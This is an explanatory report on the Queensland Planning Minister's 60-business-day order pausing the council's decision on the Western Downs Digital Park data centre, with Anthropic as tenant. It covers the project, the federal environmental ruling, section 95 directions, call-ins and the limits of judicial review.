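# Queensland's use of ministerial planning powers on the Western Downs data centre planned for Anthropic

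## The Western Downs data centre and its planning application

The Western Downs Digital Park is a data centre campus that Zerra DC, a Singapore developer, wants to build at Kogan, near Dalby in Queensland, Australia, for about A$32 billion. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has signed a lease for the first stage, which would be its first data centre in Australia. The project needs planning approval from the local government, Western Downs Regional Council. On 27 November 2026, Queensland's Deputy Premier and Planning Minister, Jarrod Bleijie, who administers the state's Planning Act 2016, ordered the council not to decide the application for 60 business days.

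The November order came late in the process, after the council had held the application for more than three months and the public comment period had closed. Two days before the order, the federal environment regulator had ruled that the project needed no further federal assessment. Queensland has no planning category for data centres, so the council was assessing one of the largest industrial proposals in the country under rules not written for such a project.

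### The site and the buildings

The site is 725.5 hectares of cattle country on the Dalby-Kogan Road, 37 kilometres north-west of Dalby and about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane. The Wambo Cattle Company owns the land and has a 24,000-head feedlot there, which the data centre would replace, according to *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West* (Craze, 2026).

For planning purposes, though, the site is industrial land. It is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which is for heavy industry that has to be kept away from houses and other sensitive neighbours. The site appealed to Zerra partly because of the electricity infrastructure nearby. According to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026), which draws on the application documents, the Braemar transmission substation is about 600 metres to the south, a 275-kilovolt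 line crosses the western part of the property, and several gas-fired power stations are nearby. The nearest town water main is about 15 kilometres away.

Zerra proposes four data centre buildings, built in four stages over four to six years. Each would have a capacity of about 360 megawatts, for a total of 1.44 gigawatts. This counts only the power drawn by the computers, so cooling and other equipment would push the site's total demand higher. Australia has about 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in operation across 163 sites, according to a Reuters figure cited in Constantin (2026), *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*. The Kogan campus alone would equal nine-tenths of that. Craze compares it with AirTrunk's SYD3 campus in western Sydney, which its promoters billed in 2021 as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China. SYD3 has a little over 320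 megawatts, so a single building at Kogan would have a similar capacity.

The proposal before the council is for 1.44 gigawatts, but some coverage gives a larger figure of 2.16 gigawatts. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) wrongly gives 2.16 gigawatts as the peak capacity of four 360-megawatt halls, when it would take six to reach that figure. An infrastructure report in the application, by the engineering firm HDR, includes an electrical design for six buildings, while the main planning, economic and transport documents all describe four. w.media noticed the mismatch and asked Urbis, the consultancy that prepared the economic assessment, whether it was an error or a sign of later expansion. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* treats the two extra buildings as a possible later addition.

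The first stage would consist of one building of 36,000 square metres, a 540-megavolt-ampere substation and a battery-backed system for conditioning the power supply, according to Data Center Map's *Western Downs Digital Park*. The plans also include backup generators, internal roads, a concrete batching plant and a workers' village. The news agency AAP reports that the village would have 1,500 units, while the application documents describe it as temporary accommodation for up to 1,500 construction workers. The economic assessment also forecasts about 1,500 direct construction jobs, so Zerra seems to expect that nearly the whole construction workforce could live on site. It forecasts about 1,400 permanent jobs at the finished campus. Urbis based the assessment on the project team's assumptions, at least for the construction period, so the job figures are best read as the applicant's own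 estimates.

Traffic would also peak during construction. According to the transport assessment, there would be 230 heavy-vehicle movements and about 200 light-vehicle movements a day at the height of the work. Some of the heavy vehicles would be oversized loads such as transformers and cranes. Once the campus is complete, the total would fall to around 120 movements a day, including 30 by heavy vehicles.

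Real Estate Source puts the value of the campus at full build-out at A$31.9 billion. AAP's report, which appeared as The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), gives it as "$32 million", too low by a factor of a thousand. Real Estate Source also reports the construction cost from the economic assessment, A$14.5 billion before goods and services tax. Press reports sometimes treat the two figures as conflicting, but they measure different things. The reason for the difference of about A$17 billion is less clear. It is most likely the computers, which an estimate of building costs would normally leave out, though "full build-out" could conceivably include the fifth and sixth buildings too.

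### Developer, backers and tenant

Zerra DC develops and operates large data centre campuses in the Asia-Pacific region. It is planning a second Australian project, an A$1.1 billion centre on the site of the former Ford factory at Campbellfield, north of Melbourne. At Kogan it is acting through a project company, WDDP Pty Ltd, which lodged the application with the landowner's consent. According to Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, an article in the markets newsletter Second Order, two Australian firms also back the project. They are Macquarie Capital, part of the Macquarie banking group, and Australian Data Centres, which has backing from the property group Dexus.

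The better evidence indicates that Anthropic is a tenant, although AAP also calls the campus "a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic". On 16 September 2026 the Queensland premier, David Crisafulli, told parliament that Anthropic had signed an agreement that day for its first Australian data centre. The Reuters report of his speech, in Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), states that the company will lease a data centre in the park. Constantin likewise reports that Zerra is developing the campus with Macquarie Capital's backing and that Anthropic signed a lease. AAP's mistake may have come from the joint statement that Zerra and Anthropic issued after the November order.

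WDDP is the applicant and is seeking approval for four buildings. Anthropic has signed a lease for stage one, which contains one of them, though Sean notes that the lease still has conditions to meet. The council's decision also covers the other three buildings, for which the reports name no tenant. The timing perhaps matters most to Anthropic, which hopes to start using the first stage in 2027. Crisafulli told parliament in September that he expected the park to open in 2027.

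### The application and the federal ruling

The council received the application on 16 August 2026. Public notification, the period when anyone may formally comment on a proposal, closed on 11 November. EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) reports 598 submissions. The council was still assessing the plans on 26 November, the day before the minister intervened.

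At the same time, the project went through a separate federal process under the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), Australia's main national environment law. A developer refers a project to the federal government if the project might affect something the Act protects. Sunwater's *Cooranga Weir project update*, which concerns an unrelated weir, explains that the public then comments on the referral, and officials review the referral and comments to decide whether the project needs approval under the Act. For the Western Downs Digital Park, this stage began on 28 September. On 25 November, the National Environmental Protection Agency decided that the project was "not a controlled action", meaning it did not need approval under the Act.

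The agency thought the campus was unlikely to have a significant impact on the matters the Act protects, which include listed threatened species and ecological communities, migratory species, and wetlands of international importance. A project judged unlikely to have such an impact needs no further federal environmental assessment.

The agency decided that the project did not need approval under the EPBC Act. AAP and MacroBusiness both misleadingly reported this ruling as an environmental approval. The Act separates the decision on whether a project needs approval (section 75) from the decision to grant or refuse that approval (section 133), and the agency made only the first. It did not find that the campus was desirable or that the site was suitable for it.

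The ruling also could not replace a decision under Queensland law. The federal test covers only the matters listed in the federal Act. The state's planning system covers whether the local roads can take the construction traffic, where the workers will live and whether the campus suits the district, and a developer whose project falls outside the federal Act still has to satisfy that system in full. The ruling on 25 November removed one possible obstacle for Zerra and avoided the months that a full federal assessment could have added, but the council had yet to make its decision.

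### How Queensland assesses a development

Under the Planning Act 2016, an assessment manager assesses and decides each development application. For the Digital Park, the biggest data centre proposal in Australia, the assessment manager is Western Downs Regional Council. Queensland's Coordinator-General, an official with special powers over major works, can instead declare a development a "coordinated project" and run a central assessment under a different Act. According to the law firm Gadens, no data centre had received such a declaration by August 2026.

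How much say the public gets depends on the kind of assessment. Under code assessment the assessment manager checks the proposal against a fixed set of written codes. There is no public notification, and third parties have no right to appeal. Impact assessment is wider. The applicant has to notify the public, people can lodge submissions, and the assessment manager may consider any relevant matter. (The name is a little confusing: "impact assessable" is a legal category of development and does not mean that somebody has carried out a study of the project's impacts.)

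It is hard to predict which of the two applies to a data centre, because Queensland law neither defines data centres as a land use nor gives them their own assessment category. New South Wales has a state-level classification for data centres above 15 megawatts, a threshold the Western Downs campus would exceed nearly a hundredfold. According to Gadens, Queensland councils fit data centres by analogy into uses their planning schemes already define, generally some form of industry or "research and technology". Most are impact assessable because of their scale. The firm adds that the lack of a framework designed for data centres arguably makes decisions easier to challenge in court, because an opponent can argue that the decision-maker applied the wrong criteria.

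Large projects can also be exempt from public notification because of how their land is zoned. At Swanbank, near Ipswich, a developer applied in 2026 to build a ten-storey data centre of more than 82,000 square metres. Della Bosca (2026), in *Ten-Storey Data Centre Revealed for Swanbank Industrial Precinct*, reports that the land's zoning for regional business and industry put the proposal on the code assessment path. Nearby residents worried about electricity, water and noise, much as people around Dalby did, but had no formal way to lodge a submission. The developer had also asked the council to apply a 2006 planning scheme that a new one had replaced only days earlier.

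For the Western Downs project, WDDP applied for a material change of use, the Act's term for putting land to a substantially new purpose. The application listed three uses: research and technology industry for the data centres, workforce accommodation for the village, and high-impact industry for the concrete plant. w.media, working from the application documents, reports that the application was subject to impact assessment. That is consistent with its public notification, which a purely code-assessable application would not have gone through.

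Impact assessment matters most because it allows members of the public to appeal the decision. Anyone who makes a valid written submission during the notification period can appeal the council's decision to the Planning and Environment Court. Gadens describes this requirement as procedural, because the person has to show only that they lodged a proper submission on time, not that the project would harm them. According to Western Downs Regional Council's guide for residents, a submission must include a name, a residential address and an email address, state which parts of the proposal the writer supports or opposes and why, and arrive before the closing date. A late submission may still be read, but it gives no right of appeal.

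With 598 submissions on file, several hundred people may be able to appeal an approval. The applicant can also appeal, and its period of 20 business days comes first. After that period ends, the council formally notifies submitters of the decision and tells them how long they have to appeal. Construction could not necessarily have begun even if the council had approved the project in late November.

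Since July 2025, the developer of a large wind or solar farm in Queensland has had to complete a social impact assessment (a study of the project's effects on the community) and sign a community benefit agreement with the local council before lodging an application. Western Downs Regional Council's *Major Developments in the Western Downs* describes the change as a way to secure long-term benefits from such projects. The change did not extend to data centres, so WDDP could lodge plans for a A$32 billion campus in August 2026 without first reaching such an agreement.

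## What the order of 27 November 2026 says

On Friday 27 November 2026, Jarrod Bleijie directed Western Downs Regional Council not to decide the Western Downs Digital Park application for 60 business days. He did so by a notice in the Queensland Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The details below come from news agencies, not from the notice itself. AAP, in The Queenslander, quoted the notice and gave the fullest account of its reasons. Reuters reported the length of the pause and the government's plan for new data-centre rules, and several outlets, including Constantin, carried its story.

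### The minister, the council and the legal power

Bleijie acted as Planning Minister, but he is also responsible for state development. Queensland Government Gazette's *Notification of the Repeal of the Far North Queensland Regional Plan 2009-2031* (2026), a Planning Act notice from May, gives his full title as Deputy Premier and Minister for State Development, Infrastructure and Planning. His office therefore includes both promoting development in the state and the power to delay one of the largest developments proposed there.

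Bleijie addressed the Kogan order to the elected council, as the assessment manager, which is unusual. The Queensland Government's list, *Minister's directions and notices*, has ten entries from 2019 to April 2025. Seven concern councils, and six of those are about amending a planning scheme or completing a planning study. In the seventh, the minister required Brisbane City Council to send him copies of certain future applications. None of the seven told a council to delay its decision on a particular project. The only directions on the list about named projects are the three Bleijie used to freeze wind farms, and he gave those to the chief executive who administers the Planning Act, a state official in his own department. There may have been other directions after April 2025.

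None of the press reports gives the section of the Act that Bleijie used, but it was almost certainly section 95. Steven Miles, an earlier planning minister, used section 94 in Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Brisbane City Council* (2021), which covered future applications. Bleijie used section 95 for the wind-farm freeze of 16 January 2025, in Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), which covered applications already lodged. Like the wind-farm applications, the Digital Park application had already been lodged, and the council had held it since August without deciding it.

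### Sixty business days

Reuters reported a freeze of 60 business days. AAP understated its length by calling the order a "60-day freeze" and a "two-month stay". Constantin repeats the Reuters figure, as does the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic首个澳洲数据中心遇阻* (2026). Howland (2026) also gives 60 business days in *State tells council to pause decision on Western Downs Digital Park*, for the trade outlet Energy Source & Distribution.

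The shorter version also appears in the headline of Stafford (2026), *State orders 60-day freeze on huge data centre plans amid community backlash*, on the energy news site Renew Economy. But Andrew Stafford also wrote the AAP story, so the headline repeats the same error and is not independent support for it.

Counting business days instead of calendar days makes the end date about a month later. Sixty calendar days from 27 November end on 26 January 2027. Sixty business days take twelve working weeks plus the summer public holidays, so they end in the second half of February at the earliest. There is no usual unit to fall back on. Bleijie set the wind-farm freeze at four months, and he used business days in a later notice with the same title, Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), dated 5 March.

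### A pause, with the application still before the council

During the pause the council can neither approve nor refuse the project, and Bleijie did not refuse it. The application remains at the stage it had reached, and nothing in the reports suggests that the developer has to lodge it again. The project had no planning approval, so the "freeze" described in headlines did not stop any approved construction.

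It is less clear whether the council may keep assessing the application in the meantime. On the wording that AAP and Reuters report, it may, because the November order delays only the decision. 凤凰网 reports first that the government postponed the assessment, then that it told the council to suspend its decision, which is closer to AAP's account of the notice. Bleijie also said that the government would continue to work with the council on the assessment, which suggests that not all assessment has to stop. Some doubt remains because his January 2025 direction told the chief executive only "to not decide" the wind-farm applications, yet his reasons described this as suspending their assessment.

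Bleijie gave a direction, which some of the coverage also confuses with a call-in. Under a direction, the council keeps the application and can decide it once the period ends, whereas in a call-in the minister takes over the application and decides it. The summary line on Stafford's Renew Economy story calls Bleijie Queensland's "call-in czar", and Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) has a section titled "What the Shift to State Approval Means", although approval has not shifted to the state.

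Howland claims more specifically that the pause will run while the state considers calling in the application, but she gives no source. AAP does not mention a call-in, and neither do Constantin or 凤凰网 in retelling the Reuters story. Voltgrid News credits the claim to Reuters in its summary line but to Howland's outlet in the article itself, so the claim seems to have only one origin.

Howland could still be right. In the January 2025 direction, Bleijie noted that he could call in the wind-farm applications during the four months, but not afterwards. If he put a similar note in the November order, she may have read a standard reminder of his powers as a plan to use them. The planned data-centre rules could also have caused the mix-up, since they would move approvals from regional councils to the state. Those rules would change the law for a whole class of projects, though, whereas in a call-in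 the minister takes over one application.

### The further assessment

AAP reports that the freeze is meant to allow further assessment of the project's economic and environmental impact against the "state interest". That is a broad legal term. In the January 2025 direction, Bleijie relied on two State interests: one affecting the economy or environment of the state or part of it, and one in achieving the purpose of the Planning Act. A project costing A$32 billion would almost certainly involve the first.

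The November order is more specific about subject matter. According to AAP, Bleijie said the project's potential social, economic and environmental impacts included effects on electricity supply and water security. The reports single out no other topics.

Beyond that, the reports describe no specific work. They mention no study, assessor or method, no further public consultation and no date for publishing results. They also mention no new demand on the developer, such as a water plan or a revised electricity report. The only instruction they describe is a prohibition on the council. On this evidence, the further assessment is Bleijie's reason for the pause rather than a task he assigned in the order. His remark about working with the council suggests that state officials will take part, but it leaves open who will examine the electricity and the water, and what each examination would have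 to show.

In the wind-farm direction, Bleijie also wrote that each application required "proper assessment", including of infrastructure, environmental and community considerations. But he commissioned no study, set no method or consultation, and asked nothing of the three applicants. The only supporting work he mentioned was briefing material his department had given him before he issued the direction. If he followed that model in November, there are no terms of reference, and residents who expect a published study of the district's water when the 60 business days end may well not get one.

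A report to parliament should give more detail. After the wind-farm freeze, Bleijie tabled the Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*, which includes a copy of the direction and explains what he considered in making it. Section 97(2) of the Planning Act gives the minister 14 sitting days to table such a report. Only days when parliament meets count, so the report on the Digital Park may not appear until well into 2027, possibly after the pause has ended.

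### Standard reasons and reasons specific to the project

The January 2025 direction gave eleven reasons for freezing three wind farms, including Bungaban, which is partly in the Western Downs. Its wording helps to separate what Bleijie says about large projects generally from what he says about the data centre.

| Subject | Wind farms, January 2025 | Digital Park, November 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
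| State interest | Economic or environmental interests of the state; achieving the Act's purpose | Economic and environmental impact, against the "state interest" |
| Scale | "Complex and significant projects" in their potential social, economic and environmental impacts | "A complex and significant project" in the same three respects |
| Electricity | A reliable and affordable supply, as a goal of state policy | Potential impact on supply |
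| Water | Not mentioned | Water security |
| Land and roads | Clearing of native vegetation; haulage across the state | Not reported |
| Public notification | None required, because the projects were code assessable | Not reported; the council's notification period had closed |
| Assessment rules | Time to consider the framework that applied | Time to finish a new framework, according to Reuters |

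Reports disagree about who used the phrase "complex and significant". AAP quotes it from the order. Constantin, 凤凰网 and Voltgrid News attribute it to the joint statement by Anthropic and the Western Downs Digital Park, but all three drew on Reuters, so they count as one source. AAP is very probably right that the words are Bleijie's, because he used nearly the same ones in the January direction, followed by the same three kinds of impact. The companies may have repeated them in their statement, or Reuters may have attributed them to the wrong party. The attribution matters because the phrase would sound like a concession that the project needs a closer look if it came from the developers. Bleijie had already applied it to wind farms of 170 to 204 turbines, so as a stock expression of his it is little guide to his view of data centres.

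Both the November order and the January wind-farm direction raise electricity. In January Bleijie cited the state's planning policy on safe, reliable and affordable energy when freezing projects that would have generated power. The Digital Park would consume power, and enough of it to make supply to other users a concern. The November order also raises water security, which the wind-farm direction does not. Of everything AAP reports from the November order, these two concerns come closest to being reasons specific to this project.

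In January, Bleijie pointed out that the wind farms were subject to code assessment, with no public notification, which helped to justify intervening before anyone decided the applications. He cannot give that reason for the Digital Park, which went through public notification and drew roughly 600 submissions (627 by Howland's count).

The state of the rules is therefore the more natural justification. In January Bleijie wanted time to consider the assessment framework that already applied to the wind farms. Queensland has no framework specific to data centres, and Reuters reports that the government wants the 60 business days to finish one. AAP does not list this among the reasons in the order, so it may come from the government's public explanation rather than the notice. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because writing rules for every data centre could involve different work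 from studying one campus and finish at a different time.

The reference to the State interest does not indicate which outcome Bleijie favours. On 5 March 2025 he directed the chief executive to decide the Bungaban application within 20 business days. That direction began with the same State interest he had listed first in January, the one affecting the state's economy or environment.

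## How ministerial directions and call-ins work

A State interest is a legal threshold that a Planning Minister must meet before giving a direction or calling in an application. The threshold is low, which is why Bleijie could cite the same State interest to freeze the Bungaban wind farm in January 2025 and to speed it up in March. Chapter 3, Part 6 of the Queensland Government's *Planning Act 2016* (2016) sets out the rules for both powers. The section numbers below come from a May 2025 reprint of the Act. The August 2026 version of the Queensland Government's *Planning Regulation 2017* (2017), which provides the procedural details, still refers to the same section numbers.

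### The State interest test

Under section 91, the minister may use either power only if the matter involves, or is likely to involve, a State interest. An interest qualifies under the Act's dictionary if the Planning Minister "considers" that it affects the economy or environment of Queensland or one of its regions, or the achievement of the Act's purpose. Bleijie quoted the definition in the Queensland Government's *Proposed Call In Notice Reedy Creek Key Resource Area Project* (2026), which concerned a quarry on the Gold Coast.

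Because the test is what the minister "considers", he only has to believe that a project affects the state's economy, not prove it. Even if he could not point to an economic or environmental effect, he could rely on the Act's purpose, which is broad. *An alternative way to challenge development*, a 2019 factsheet from the Environmental Defenders Office, a legal centre, explains that the purpose is an efficient, transparent and accountable planning system that helps to achieve ecological sustainability, which includes natural systems, economic development and the wellbeing of communities. Almost any large project would probably affect at least one of these.

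Justice Freeburn of the Supreme Court of Queensland read the test in much the same way in a 2023 decision on the call-in of a waste facility at Ebenezer, west of Ipswich. He held that the definition "imposes little by way of practical restraint on the Minister's powers", according to the Queensland Judgments case note *Austin BMI Pty Ltd v Deputy Premier* (2023). Section 91 applies to directions as well as call-ins, so his reading should hold for the November order too.

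A project the size of the Digital Park therefore meets the test easily. In practice, the test mainly requires the minister to name a State interest in the notice and give reasons.

### Directions

Section 95 covers undecided applications. The minister may direct the decision-maker to carry out one of its functions within a reasonable time, to decide the application within a stated period, or to wait for a stated period before deciding it. Either stated period must be at least 20 business days. There is no maximum, so the minister could lawfully freeze a decision for much longer than the 60 business days Bleijie chose.

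The minister may also direct the decision-maker to attach particular conditions to any approval, or to give a preliminary approval, which approves a project in principle but does not yet allow building to start. But section 95 does not let him order a refusal, so Bleijie would have to call in the Digital Park if he wanted to refuse it himself.

Under section 92, the minister need not consult anyone before giving a direction or consider any material that people send him about it, so the several hundred people who had commented on the Digital Park had no right to a say in whether Bleijie froze it. He publishes the direction in the gazette, with his reasons and the State interest, and gives copies to the decision-maker, the applicant and most referral agencies (the bodies that advise on or control particular aspects of an application), but not to submitters. The council must comply, and if it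 does not, the minister can hold that against it when using his other powers.

The Act also clears up some of the doubt about what the council may do during the pause. Under section 95(4), the "process for administering the application" stops when the minister gives the direction. This means the council's assessment timetable stops and no formal step falls due, whereas in press accounts only the decision has to wait. Council staff can probably still read submissions and talk to state officials, as Bleijie suggested they would, because section 95 does not forbid informal work.

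The "balance of the process" restarts the day after the stated period ends, and the council then has only the time it had left on 27 November to make its decision. In March 2025, for example, Bleijie gave the chief executive 20 business days to decide the Bungaban application, the shortest period section 95 allows. In his notice, reprinted in the Department of State Development, Infrastructure and Planning's *Directions under section 95 of the Planning Act 2016* (2025), he added that the chief executive's existing deadline would arrive sooner, after 12 business days. Bleijie then told parliament that he had directed a decision "within 12 business days", which was the time left before the existing deadline rather than the 20 days given in the direction.

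The freeze also prevents WDDP, the developer, from going to court over the delay. If an assessment manager runs out of time to decide an application, the applicant can generally treat it as refused and appeal. Section 229 of the *Planning Act 2016* allows that appeal at any time after the "deemed refusal" happens. The council cannot miss a deadline while the freeze lasts, so the delay does not lead to a deemed refusal that WDDP could appeal.

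Parliament learns of a direction afterwards, through the section 97 report. The department's report on the March and April 2025 directions gives an idea of what to expect. In it, Bleijie said he had received a briefing note, a preliminary assessment report by departmental officers, a draft of the gazette notice and a human rights assessment. He repeated the reasons from the notices almost word for word. He attached the notices but not the preliminary assessment, so members of parliament learned that officials had assessed the wind farms but not what the officials had found. Section 97 does not give parliament a vote on the direction.

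### The limit on calling in after a freeze

In the January 2025 direction, Bleijie noted that he could not call in the wind farms once the four months were over. Under section 95(2), the minister "may not call in the application after the stated period ends". The section also requires a direction not to decide to state that the minister may call in the application, or give a further direction, within that period.

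The rule almost certainly binds Bleijie. It applies to every section 95 direction not to decide, whatever the project and whether the decision-maker is a council or a state official, and the minister cannot waive it. The November order should therefore contain the same reminder about call-ins, which makes it more likely that Howland was relying on standard wording.

By choosing a freeze, Bleijie seems to have given up a Planning Minister's usual option of waiting for the council's decision and calling in the application if he dislikes the result. Under the Planning Regulation, where there are submitters, a minister can normally start a call-in up to 50 business days after the applicant receives the decision notice, and sometimes later if somebody appeals. Bleijie called in the Moonlight Range wind farm after it was approved and then cancelled the permit, according to RenewEconomy's *Queensland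 LNP calls in four hour big battery*. On the plain words of section 95(2), he could not do the same at Kogan once the freeze has run out, so he has to decide whether to take over the application or leave it with the council before he knows what the council will do.

The minister also has to complete the call-in before the freeze ends. Under section 103, he calls in an application by giving a call-in notice, which follows a proposed call-in notice. He has to allow at least five business days between the two for representations, and he has to consider them. If he waited until the last week of the freeze, he would probably be too late.

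One of two remaining uncertainties is whether a second freeze, ordered before the first expired, would give Bleijie more time to call in the application. The wording allows either reading. Section 95 permits a further direction, and each direction has its own stated period, so the government could argue that a new period brings a new deadline. WDDP could answer that the call-in power is permanently lost when the original period ends.

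The other concerns a proposed call-in notice given late in the freeze. Under the regulation, such a notice itself stops the assessment, and if the minister then does nothing, the process does not restart until 25 business days after the time for representations ends. A late notice might therefore delay the council beyond the 60 business days, even though Bleijie could no longer complete the call-in.

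The limit applies only to call-ins. While the application is undecided, Bleijie can still give the council other directions after the freeze, such as to decide by a certain date or to impose particular conditions.

### Call-ins

Residents have no formal way to apply for a call-in, as the EDO factsheet notes, but anyone can write to the minister and ask for one. Three members of parliament and two members of the public did so before the Reedy Creek notice. In the Ebenezer case, the developer asked for a call-in after the council refused the landfill part of its project.

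To call in an application, the minister must first give a proposed call-in notice under section 102 to the decision-maker, the applicant, the referral agencies other than the chief executive, and every submitter he knows of. The notice must include his reasons, the point from which he proposes to restart the assessment, and whether he intends to have the decision-maker do some or all of the assessment. If the application is undecided, the process stops on the day he gives the notice. At Kogan, the direction has already stopped it.

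Recipients can then make representations for a period set by the minister, which must be at least five business days. Bleijie allowed ten for Reedy Creek, according to *Crisafulli Government to issue proposed call-in notice for Reedy Creek Quarry* (Bleijie, 2026). The representations concern whether the minister should take over the application, which is a narrower question than whether he should approve the project. He must consider them but need not read them all himself. At Ebenezer, the minister's department summarised 61 representations, totalling 738 pages, in seven and a half pages, and Justice Freeburn found this acceptable. With nearly 600 submitters to notify at Kogan, Bleijie would very likely rely on a summary too.

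After the time for representations closes, the minister has 20 business days to give a call-in notice or tell the recipients that he will not proceed. At Kogan, the end of the freeze could shorten that period. If he decides against a call-in, the council's process resumes from where it stopped.

If the minister goes ahead, section 104 cancels any decision the council has made on the application and ends any appeal against it. He then chooses the point from which the assessment restarts. If Bleijie restarted the Digital Park's assessment before public notification, residents could lodge new submissions. They could not do so if he restarted it after notification, and he could move towards a decision much faster.

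The minister can assess the application himself or base his decision on an assessment he directs the council to make. Either way, the council must give him all reasonable help. Under section 105, he may consider anything he thinks relevant and need not consider the referral agencies' responses. The duties that bind a council to the planning codes do not apply to him. He has 30 business days to decide after the last procedural step, such as a referral agency's response or the close of submissions, and can extend this to 50. Section 106 then requires him to table a report explaining the decision within 14 sitting days. There is no separate report when he takes over the application, so parliament may not get a formal account until after he has decided it.

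Nobody can appeal the minister's decision to the Planning and Environment Court. The developer, WDDP, would lose its right to appeal against a refusal or an unwelcome condition, and submitters would lose their right to appeal against an approval.

The EDO factsheet is still a sound guide to this sequence, although it dates from September 2019. It is right about the recipients of the notice (apart from the exception for the chief executive), the 20 business days and the absence of an appeal. A few details need correcting:

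- The factsheet gives the minimum time for representations as five days. The Planning Regulation specifies business days.
- It describes the assessment after a call-in as effectively starting again. Under section 104 the assessment restarts from whatever point the minister picks, which may be near the end.
- It states that the decision-maker cannot cancel an application after receiving the proposed call-in notice. The prohibition in section 102 is on cancelling a development approval.

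EDO says the minister may call in an application at any stage of a council's assessment, but it doesn't mention that a freeze sets an end date for that power. This is the more serious gap for anyone using EDO's account to follow the Digital Park.

| | Direction not to decide | Call-in |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The council, once the stated period ends | The Planning Minister |
| What stops | The council's process and its deadlines | The council's process; any earlier decision loses its effect and any appeal ends |
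| Consultation beforehand | None required | At least 5 business days for representations |
| Appeals on the merits | The applicant and submitters keep them | None |
| Time limits | At least 20 business days; no maximum | 20 business days to call in after representations close; then 30 to decide, or 50 if extended |
| Report to parliament | Within 14 sitting days of the direction | Within 14 sitting days of notice of the decision |

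The state's other ways of intervening are mostly unavailable for a data centre. In August 2026, Parliament excluded data centres from its new regime for "State strategic projects", as Gadens' *Queensland passes landmark critical minerals and State strategic projects legislation* (2026) explains. The Planning Act's scheme for "State facilitated development", under which the chief executive takes over an application, is for mainly residential projects.

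### What judicial review can still test

When the minister issues a direction, the council's eventual decision can still be appealed in the usual way. In an appeal on the merits, the Planning and Environment Court can examine the traffic, noise or water evidence for itself and reach a different decision. Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland* (2026) treats the ease of bringing such appeals as a real litigation risk for data centre developers.

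Judicial review is much narrower, because the Supreme Court looks at whether the minister used his power lawfully, not whether he made a good decision. Section 231 narrows it further. Where the Act provides no appeal, a decision is final unless the court finds "jurisdictional error", which roughly means that the decision-maker exceeded the limits of the power. People can also ask for a statement of reasons.

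The Ebenezer case shows how hard it is to get a court to overturn a call-in. The council had approved the resource recovery part of the facility and refused the landfill. The developer, Wanless, appealed, then asked the minister to call in the application. The call-in ended the appeal. Local residents and competing waste companies challenged it in the Supreme Court and lost on every ground, according to Hanmore, Thorogood and Hoch's *Application for judicial review of Minister's call in decision refused* (2023), written for the law firm MinterEllison.

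The challengers' main argument was apprehended bias, meaning that a fair-minded observer might reasonably suspect the minister of not having an open mind. Wanless had hired a lobbying firm that donated to the governing party. Justice Freeburn accepted that the rule against bias applies to call-ins, and Hanmore and colleagues note that a proven case would have entitled the challengers to relief. But he set a demanding standard. A minister who proposes a call-in must already be inclined to make one, so that inclination does not prove bias. The minister also does not have to treat similar applications alike. Justice Freeburn found that the challengers had not shown that the donations had any logical connection with the decision, or that the minister knew of them.

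The judge also rejected the complaints about procedure. He found no general right to be heard beyond the notice and representations the Act provides for. He found the minister's short list of 12 reasons sufficient, partly because the minister had only 20 business days to act, and found that it gave the decision an intelligible justification. The residents' human rights arguments also failed. Even a proven breach would not have been a jurisdictional error, so the court could not have set the call-in aside on that basis, according to Queensland Judgments.

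A challenge to the November order would probably have even fewer grounds. Section 92 allows Bleijie to ignore representations, so nobody could challenge the order on that basis. A court could still check that he gave reasons and named a State interest, that the period was long enough, and that he acted rationally and without apparent bias. Timing would also be a problem, because a case that moved at the pace of the Ebenezer one would finish long after a freeze of 60 business days. The minister called in the Ebenezer application in January 2022, and Justice Freeburn gave judgment in May 2023, more than 15 months later.

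### The argument over ministerial discretion

Critics of call-ins object mainly to the loss of merits appeals. At Kogan, several hundred submitters may be able to ask a court to reconsider an approval, and a call-in would take that option away from all of them. The Ebenezer residents argued that losing the appeal infringed their rights to property and to a fair hearing. Justice Freeburn rejected this argument, holding that a right of appeal created by the Planning Act is not property and that a fair hearing does not require every decision to go through a court. Parliament was therefore entitled to let call-ins remove appeals, but the ruling does not show that this is good policy.

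The objection also concerns how much the minister alone decides: whether a State interest exists, whether to take over the application, where the assessment restarts, which considerations count and whether the project goes ahead. He makes these decisions in a political setting. Justice Freeburn rejected the bias argument, reasoning that donations and lobbying are part of the political process and that a fair-minded observer would know this. That may well be right in law, but it does little to reassure people worried about influence over planning decisions, because it means a court will not treat ordinary political pressure as a defect.

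Governments of both parties have defended the power. The Queensland Government's *Ministerial call-ins* (2025) describes call-ins as a way to protect the state's economic and environmental interests, used "only in exceptional circumstances", although Part 6 contains no such restriction. Resources Review reports that when Steven Miles, as Labor's planning minister, proposed to call in a coal-fired power station near Alpha, he pointed out that the small Barcaldine council had never assessed anything of that size. He also wanted to give the public a say, because the application was code assessable and would otherwise have gone through without consultation.

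Miles's argument about public input does not apply to the Digital Park, because many people have already commented on the project. His argument about scale is much stronger, because a campus of this size could affect electricity users far from Dalby who cannot vote for Western Downs Regional Council.

Defenders also point to accountability. Justice Freeburn read the Act as deliberately giving the discretion to a minister "who is responsible to Parliament". That responsibility is real, but the minister reports on a called-in application after deciding it, and to a single-chamber parliament in which his own party has the majority. Voters can remove a government, but they judge it on its whole record and, unlike an appeal court, cannot correct a mistake about one site's traffic or water.

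A project's effects on the whole state are a good reason for a state minister to decide it. They are a weaker reason for removing the right to appeal, because a court could in principle review a minister's planning decision on the merits, as it does a council's. Speed and certainty are a better justification for removing appeals, though residents may not value them as highly as a developer with a tenant waiting may.

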